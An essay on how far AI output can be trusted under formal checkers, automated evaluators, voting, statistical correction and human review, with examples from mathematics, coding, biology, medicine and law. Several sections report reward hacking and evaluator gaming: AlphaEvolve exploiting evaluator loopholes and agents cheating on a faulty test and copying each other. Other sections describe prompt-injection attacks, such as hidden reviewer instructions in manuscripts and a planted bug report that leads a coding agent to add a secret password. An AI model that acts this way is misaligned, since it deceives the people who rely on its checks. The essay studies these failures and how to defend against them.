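Few checkers are perfectly sound. If a checker accepts every right answer and also a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

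(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A weak model needs a much stricter checker than a strong one to keep errors equally rare among the accepted answers. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. If the model is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right 1% of the time, about 50% of them are wrong, because the model produces 99 wrong answers for every right one. To get back to 1%, the checker could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong answers.

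### Proofs checked by Lean

Mathematical proofs have the soundest checkers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof reduces every line of an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. In Lean, a programming language in which people can also write theorems and proofs, a small program called the kernel verifies these steps. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (statements assumed without proof) that the proof uses. This is true no matter who or what wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that found it.

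In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture along with 371 other results. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which roughly means as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, so mathematicians could accept the theorem before they understood why it was true. A day later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the new proofs, if any. He also quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

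Some proofs are too long for anyone to check by reading. In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to read it all.

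Formal checking also finds mistakes in work that people wrote and reviewed. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. But only about a third of OpenAI's October results came with formal proofs, so the others still depend on slower and less certain checks.

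### Can Lean accept a false proof?

The kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in it that would have let a malicious file "prove" any statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026). The other was discovered through Ramana Kumar's supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof did not contain an exception to the conjecture, but it led to the discovery that the kernel was missing a check.

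The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda did make the check that the kernel lacked, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that the same proof exploited. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. The developers published a fix an hour after receiving the report of the kernel bug.

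A second checker still helped, because the false proof had to exploit a different bug in each one, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it. An ordinary mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger the kernel bug, which can be reached only through code that bypasses Lean's normal front end. But a loop that makes thousands of attempts is in effect searching for anything the checker will accept, including proofs that exploit its bugs. Lean's reference manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

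Flaws outside the kernel can mislead people too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits made Lean's editor show its usual check marks beside a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem. The company traced the flaw to a function that handles pieces of text.

When a false proof would have serious consequences, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator checks the submitted proof against it. Lean's documentation guarantees that a proof that passes proves the same statement, uses only the axioms the person allowed, and satisfies the kernel. The guarantee assumes that the kernel has no bugs. The false Collatz proof relied on a kernel bug that could be exploited even with comparator, as Lean (2026) warned when it released the fix.

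### Programs with automatic scores

In many problems, the goal is to find the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing of circles in a square, and a program can score each candidate. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to search for such objects. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores programs. A language model writes altered versions of the better programs, the evaluator scores them, and the model works from the best ones in the next round.

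The programs that AlphaEvolve improves are often search methods themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, so a single request to a language model can lead to millions of quick trials. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several.

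An evaluator can be very reliable when it checks a finite object exactly. For example, it can check a method for multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, using as few multiplications as possible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications instead of the classic method's 49. Anyone can confirm such a method by working through the algebra.

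Automatic checking can also make a weaker model the better buy. Georgiev and colleagues found that, on one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many requests as an expensive one, but its tokens cost roughly 15 to 30 times less. Beating the best published result with the cheap model cost a few dollars. Zellinger and Thomson's advice to buy the strongest model assumes that mistakes are costly, but here the evaluator discards them. On a harder problem, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions, and a low price per attempt does not help when *p* is close to zero.

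### Software checked by tests

Programmers check most software with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a description of a problem to fix. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the model's patch (its proposed change to the code). The first set, which failed before the original fix, checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second, which already passed, checks whether the patch has broken anything.

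Tests are much less sound than a proof because they cover so few cases. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A programmer might test twenty of them, and those tests will miss an error on any other input.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change may reject a different but equally valid solution. This wastes attempts but doesn't let mistakes through, so it is usually less harmful than accepting bad work.

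### Proteins checked in a laboratory

In biology, the checker may be a physical experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes using language models to design proteins that bind (attach to) a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding a protein involved in a disease.

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins for five targets. Specialized biology models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected candidates for testing. The company Onava made 322 of the designs and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19% in its own experiments. If both rates carried over to a new project, a laboratory would need to make about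 nine GPT-6.2 designs or five RFdiffusion designs for each one that binds. Using GPT-6.2 would therefore be more expensive, but the laboratory would discard the failures either way.

The average hides large differences between targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 successes for one target, 8, 5 and 3 for others, and 1 for the last. Laboratory measurements also produce false positives. If the experiment wrongly reported binding for 1% of the designs that don't bind, it would add about three false successes to the total. A laboratory would therefore want to repeat the test on the last target's single success before relying on it.

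Binding is also only an early step towards a useful drug. oaoage notes that later tests must establish whether a protein binds only its target, is stable, has the desired biological effect and is safe. The first experiment is still valuable because it reduces the number of candidates for those slower tests from 322 to 35.

### Answers that pass but don't do the job

A proof establishes only the statement in the file, which may not be the guarantee people wanted. The programmer's blog kirancodes.me discusses a file-compression library with a Lean proof that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A compressor that left every file unchanged could satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover decompressing a damaged or malicious file that the library's compressor didn't produce.

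AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean may mistranslate a definition or a theorem, and the kernel cannot compare the result with the textbook. Quanta Magazine reports that a May 2026 Meta paper claiming to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors. Experts were satisfied with later work, including Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Someone still has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, but that is far less work than reading millions of lines of proof.

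Automatic scores are easier to exploit. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. For example, a problem may require a function that is positive everywhere, while the evaluator checks it only at certain points. The search can then find a function that dips below zero between those points and scores higher by doing so. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that some programs got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled. AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator, but it can exploit flaws that are already there.

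One remedy is to use a fast check during the search and a stricter one on the result. The stricter check can be slow and use a lot of computing power because it runs only once. For one geometric problem, Georgiev and colleagues had a second AI system prove that AlphaEvolve's construction worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean. But the Lean step succeeded only for a fairly elementary proof, and the researchers checked harder cases by hand.

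For software, METR (2026) measured how often code passes its tests without being good enough to use. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to judge 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the models' results for that strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

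Some of the rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's style, which would matter little in a script that someone runs once. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their basic function. A model with a higher test score can therefore produce more good patches and also more bad ones that the tests miss.

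The study probably overstates the problem for current models. The newest model it covered was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models couldn't revise their patches after criticism, as human programmers usually do. METR thinks that better instructions could prevent many of the rejections. The result doesn't show in how many patches the models deliberately gamed the tests, since an incomplete fix can pass by accident, but someone who installs the code gets a faulty program either way.

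### Does the check also stop attackers?

If the checker is sound, an attacker gains little by fooling the model. Suppose someone hides a prompt injection in a paper that a model reads while working on a theorem. The model may produce nonsense on every attempt, but the checker will reject it all. The attacker can waste computing time and prevent an answer, but can't get the system to return a false theorem. This makes the use adversarially robust even with a vulnerable model, so the operator doesn't need to know how often attacks on the model succeed.

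A checker protects only against the problems it tests for. An attacker who plants instructions in a bug report might get a coding agent to fix the bug and also add a secret password. Every test would still pass because the fix works. Tests written to catch accidental mistakes are much weaker against sabotage, because a saboteur can leave the tested behaviour intact.

The protection also disappears if the attacker can change what the machine checks. Comparator's instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, apply when the untrusted party controls only the file containing the proof. They include a warning not to compile that file beforehand, because compiling it could alter the trusted statement and make comparator check a different theorem. A coding agent that can edit its own tests creates the same problem, since an attacker who controls the agent can make any code pass.

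Sometimes the check is dangerous because it requires running the output. Testing a program means executing it, and a malicious program can delete files or steal passwords before the test finishes. Similarly, laboratories have to make a protein before they can test it, and a binding experiment won't show whether it is toxic. Any screening for dangerous designs has to come before the laboratory makes them.

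Even proofs can carry this risk, because a Lean file may contain code that runs while Lean builds the proof. According to Lean's manual, building a malicious library can compromise the user's computer, after which no further check can be trusted. Comparator therefore builds the proof in a sandbox, which restricts the code's access to the rest of the computer. It then exports the finished proof and checks it outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere.

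## Which uses work because errors average out?

For most work, no program can check whether an answer is right. A use may still tolerate errors if it combines many outputs so that the mistakes largely cancel. A system can ask a model the same question several times and use the most common answer. When only a total matters, it can add up thousands of model-generated labels and correct the result using a small human-labelled sample.

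### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would typically make its first mistake within the first few hundred.

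The system sent the model separate requests for each move. Each request contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the new position. The system repeated the request until one answer had *k* more votes than any other, then went on to the next move. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

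Suppose that only two answers compete, that each vote is right with probability *p*, and that errors are independent. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer now wins. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

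1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

For *p* = 0.99 and a lead of *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, or about one expected error in the whole puzzle. For *k* = 4, it goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, or roughly once in a hundred puzzles, and requires only about a third more votes.

The model in the experiment, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini, made fewer mistakes than this example assumes, on the order of one in a thousand moves. With *k* = 3, the system solved the entire puzzle without an error. The mistakes were also close to independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong both times. But a few moves were much harder for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

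### Why most work is harder than the puzzle

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can follow instructions for a very long time. The prompt included the strategy, so the model never had to devise a plan. Each move depends only on the current position, so a request needs almost no history. Because correct answers are also identical, software can count votes by looking for exact matches. This would rarely work for meeting summaries, since two good ones would almost never match word for word.

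The puzzle's moves are also about equally easy. Voting depends on this because it favors the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with *k* = 3, and less than 2% with *k* = 10.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it 76% of the time with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12, and never with 13, which takes only 195 moves. The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones.

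The researchers got o4-mini to solve the 13-piece version by having it predict several moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. This can't catch a mistake that all the votes share, because the system accepts a unanimous answer immediately. They also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixed group of models might do better on this puzzle.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

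On many other tasks, mixing models helps much less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

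*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a vote. If *n* voters have a correlation of *γ* between them, their votes are worth about as much as those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models when they gave trading signals for shares. The three models were therefore worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%. That figure implies that a single model was right about 60% of the time, so the vote added essentially nothing.

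A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a sound checker could have picked out correct answers that the vote missed.

### When agents copy each other

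Agents also stop being independent when they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, for instance by writing code that just returned the expected answer, and the instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

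In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted. When the team's record showed a cheat that had passed, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

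The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest code could never pass the faulty test, so the results are better evidence of how far cheating can spread than of how often it starts in ordinary work.

A voting system should collect every vote before any agent can see the others. If a hundred agents copy one answer, their agreement is worth little more than a single vote. Meyerson and colleagues' system met this condition because no request contained another request's answer to the same move.

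### Correcting the total instead of each label

In bulk labelling, a model sorts many texts into categories, for example to estimate what share of a company's customer reviews complain about delivery. No single label matters much, but many models make more mistakes in one direction than the other, so their errors don't fully cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that this direction differs between models, so a researcher who switches models halfway through a project may reverse the result without noticing.

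More machine labels can't remove this bias, but researchers can measure it with a small human-labelled sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. To estimate an average, the researcher averages the machine labels over all the texts, then subtracts the model's average error (machine label minus human label) on the sample.

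Suppose a model labels 100,000 reviews and marks 30% as complaints about delivery. People and the model then each label another 1,000 reviews, chosen at random from the same source. The model marks 80 reviews as complaints when people do not, and misses 20 that people do mark. It therefore overstates complaints by 60 in 1,000, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 24%.

The 95% margin of error is

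1.96 × √(*σ*²ₑ/*n* + *σ*²/*N*)

Here *σ*²ₑ is the variance of the model's errors on the *n* human-labelled texts, and *σ*² is the variance of its labels on the other *N* texts. In the example, the corrected estimate has a margin of 1.9 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 2.6 points, and people would have to label about 1,850 reviews to reduce it to 1.9. Someone who used the model's labels without correction would report a wrong figure, 30%, with a misleadingly small margin of 0.3 points.

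The method works even if the model is inaccurate and its errors are correlated with those of every other model. But the sample must be random and come from the same population as the other texts, and the model must not have learned from the sample's human labels. A poor model can also make the margin of error wider than it would be with human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that avoids this by giving the machine labels less weight when they are less useful.

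Researchers also have to measure the errors separately for each group they compare. Suppose the model overstates complaints by 10 points in one city and 2 in another. Subtracting the average error of 6 points from both would still leave a false difference of 8 points. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of models that label online conversations, warns that neither good overall agreement with human labels nor a correction for overall error rates solves this kind of problem.

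### How often do machine labels lead to false findings?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of relying on machine labels in research. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with machine labels. One hypothesis concerned whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

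The machine labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the largest models and half the time with the smallest. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. Careful wording of the prompt had little effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion was greatest, at nearly 70%, for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Some of those borderline results would probably also have changed if a second group of people had labelled the texts, so the model did not cause every disagreement. The models were much older than today's, and the best known was GPT-4o. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but a model's accuracy explained much less of the risk than the choice of task did.

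Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections similar to prediction-powered inference. These brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the false negative rate, the share of real differences that the analysis missed, by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected estimate has an accurate margin of error, but that margin is wide when there are few human labels. With 100 human labels instead of 1,000, the margin in the example above would be about 6 points, so the company could easily miss a real five-point rise in complaints.

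Bulk labelling therefore works well for finding large differences or for measuring a total to within a few points. It saves much less human work when the answer depends on a small difference.

A dishonest researcher can also exploit the errors. Baumann and colleagues tried different models and reworded the prompt, and could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect. Readers of the finished paper would find this manipulation very hard to detect.

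### What an attacker does to an average

Outsiders can influence a total through the texts they control, and the more texts they control, the more they can change it. Someone who hides instructions in 100 of 100,000 reviews can change the measured share of complaints by at most 0.1 percentage points, while someone who controls 10,000 of them can change it by up to 10 points.

A random human-labelled sample can correct for hidden instructions. People don't see or follow them, so the attack shows up as ordinary model error. The sample can't correct for an attack that begins after the company has drawn it, or for fake reviews, which fool people too.

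Averaging gives much less protection when each decision concerns a single text written entirely by the attacker, as in peer review, where researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. AI reviews appeal to overworked editors. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rated AI reviews above those by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

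In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some authors were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts. It rejects one defence of the practice, that the instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors.

Early tests gave conflicting results on how well the trick worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one of the real instructions and found it made little difference, because the model already praised the paper without it. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple instructions could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models already recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without them.

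*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 898 papers, avoided this problem by looking at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10. A hidden instruction raised the score to at least 8 for 71% of these papers when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer, but for fewer than 2% with GPT-5.4. Newer models can therefore be much more resistant, although the study tried only one method of hiding the text and did not adapt it to each model.

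Publishers and conferences have begun to punish both authors who plant instructions for AI reviewers and reviewers who break rules on using AI. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a paper containing phrases such as "immediately write a positive review". The organizers of the ICML 2026 conference also hid instructions in every submission, which would subtly influence any AI-written review so that they could recognize it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers had broken the conference's rules on AI, and that the organizers rejected 497 papers connected with them.

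Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) tested software that rewords papers' abstracts without changing their scientific content. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had originally recommended rejection. It took about five minutes and cost $1 per paper. An editor can search a file for hidden text, but a reworded abstract looks like normal editing.

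Adding more AI reviewers would not solve this. The rewording raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores by an average of 1.31 points out of 10. If three reviewers all share that weakness, their average score also rises by 1.31 points.

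## Does human review make an unreliable model safe to use?

Human review is a common safeguard for work that no program can check. For example, an editor who can't rely on AI reviewers can still read the paper. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. How much safety human review adds depends on how many of the model's failures the reviewers notice.

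### How many failures get past the reviewer?

In the earlier formula for net value, the share of outputs that are wrong and go uncaught is *p*(1 − *d*), where *p* is the model's failure rate and 1 − *d* is the share of failures the reviewer misses. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer misses one mistake in ten, 1% of its outputs are uncaught mistakes. Cutting the model's failure rate to 1% would reduce this to 0.1% if the reviewer still missed one mistake in ten, but reviewers tend to miss a larger share of mistakes as the model improves.

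One reason is that people overlook rare things more often. Psychologists study this by asking people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. It arises mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, not because they become worse at telling targets from other objects.

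If a model's error rate fell from 10% to 1% while the share of errors its reviewer missed rose from 10% to 40%, uncaught errors would fall from 1% of outputs to 0.4%. That is a 2.5-fold improvement after review, from a tenfold improvement in the model.

These numbers may not apply to tasks like reading a contract, which differs from searching an X-ray. In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only when researchers told people after each case whether they had been right. Many reviewers never learn what they missed, so the effect may be weaker for them.

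Adding reviewers helps only partly. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses. But when only 10% of the images were positive, individuals in one experiment missed more than half of the positive ones. Taking a majority vote then misses even more, just as it increases errors when a model is usually wrong.

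The miss rate also rises as a model improves, because its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 answers, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are plausible. The reviewer misses 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the plausible ones, or 12.5 mistakes on average. If a new model makes only the 10 plausible mistakes, an equally attentive reviewer misses 8 on average. The model's error rate has fallen by 90%, but uncaught mistakes have fallen by only 36%.

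### What happens when doctors get wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a review of older research on aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. Busy people give less attention to a job that a machine seems to have done already.

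*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

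Training in using AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could use recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

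Real models give wrong advice much less than half the time, so the trial exaggerates the total harm. But it may understate how often doctors would accept a given error, since people who see many errors have more reason to become suspicious. Every doctor in the trial had access to the model, so the results can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the model's imperfect advice helped them overall.

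But the published figures imply that the model alone was right on about 88% of the questions three doctors had rated. The doctors might have scored higher by always accepting its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews other trials, including one from 2026, in which doctors working with a model did not clearly beat the model alone. These tests used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and decided what to record, so they don't show that a clinic could do without the doctor, a question for a later section.

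### When the model checks the doctor

The best-known favourable evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open a red alert before they continue, but can then ignore it.

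*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. OpenAI, which made the model, funded the study and helped write it. The raters also judged records rather than patients, so better note-taking may explain some of the improvement.

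*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized trial, measured patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, failure was estimated to be less likely with the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The tool improved the clinicians' notes and treatment plans. The results make a large benefit to patients unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

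The clinicians erred mainly by ignoring good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many serious problems unresolved as those who didn't, and Penda had to coach them to respond. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened the tool's effect.

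In Penda's design, the clinician does the work and the model reviews it, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. If the model misses an error, the patient gets the same care as they would have without the model. The clinician has also usually formed an opinion before seeing any advice. Penda's results are therefore good evidence for using a model as a second reader, but only weak evidence that a person can catch a model's mistakes when the model does the work.

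### Can members of the public check medical advice?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

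When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people without a model. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them, who did no better than people without a model.

People often left out information the models needed, and often didn't use the relevant suggestions the models gave them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message omitted important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in people's final lists, so participants were hardly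 better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A model correctly told one of them to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone without medical training who receives only the second answer has little reason to doubt it.

The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also only imagining an illness. But developers can't assume that better test scores mean the problem is solved, because neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do.

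### Why do invented citations still reach the courts?

Many court filings have cited cases that don't exist, even though lawyers should find invented citations easy to catch. They know how to look up a case, it takes a few minutes, and a judge may punish them if they don't.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

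The count can't be turned into an error rate because it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many people used AI and checked its work properly. Some of the growth may come from wider use of AI and closer scrutiny by courts. But the cases show that the threat of punishment doesn't ensure that people check the AI's work.

Courts have responded with fines and new rules. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the first such cases, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also warns that specialized legal research tools aren't a sufficient check, since a 2025 article found that these tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

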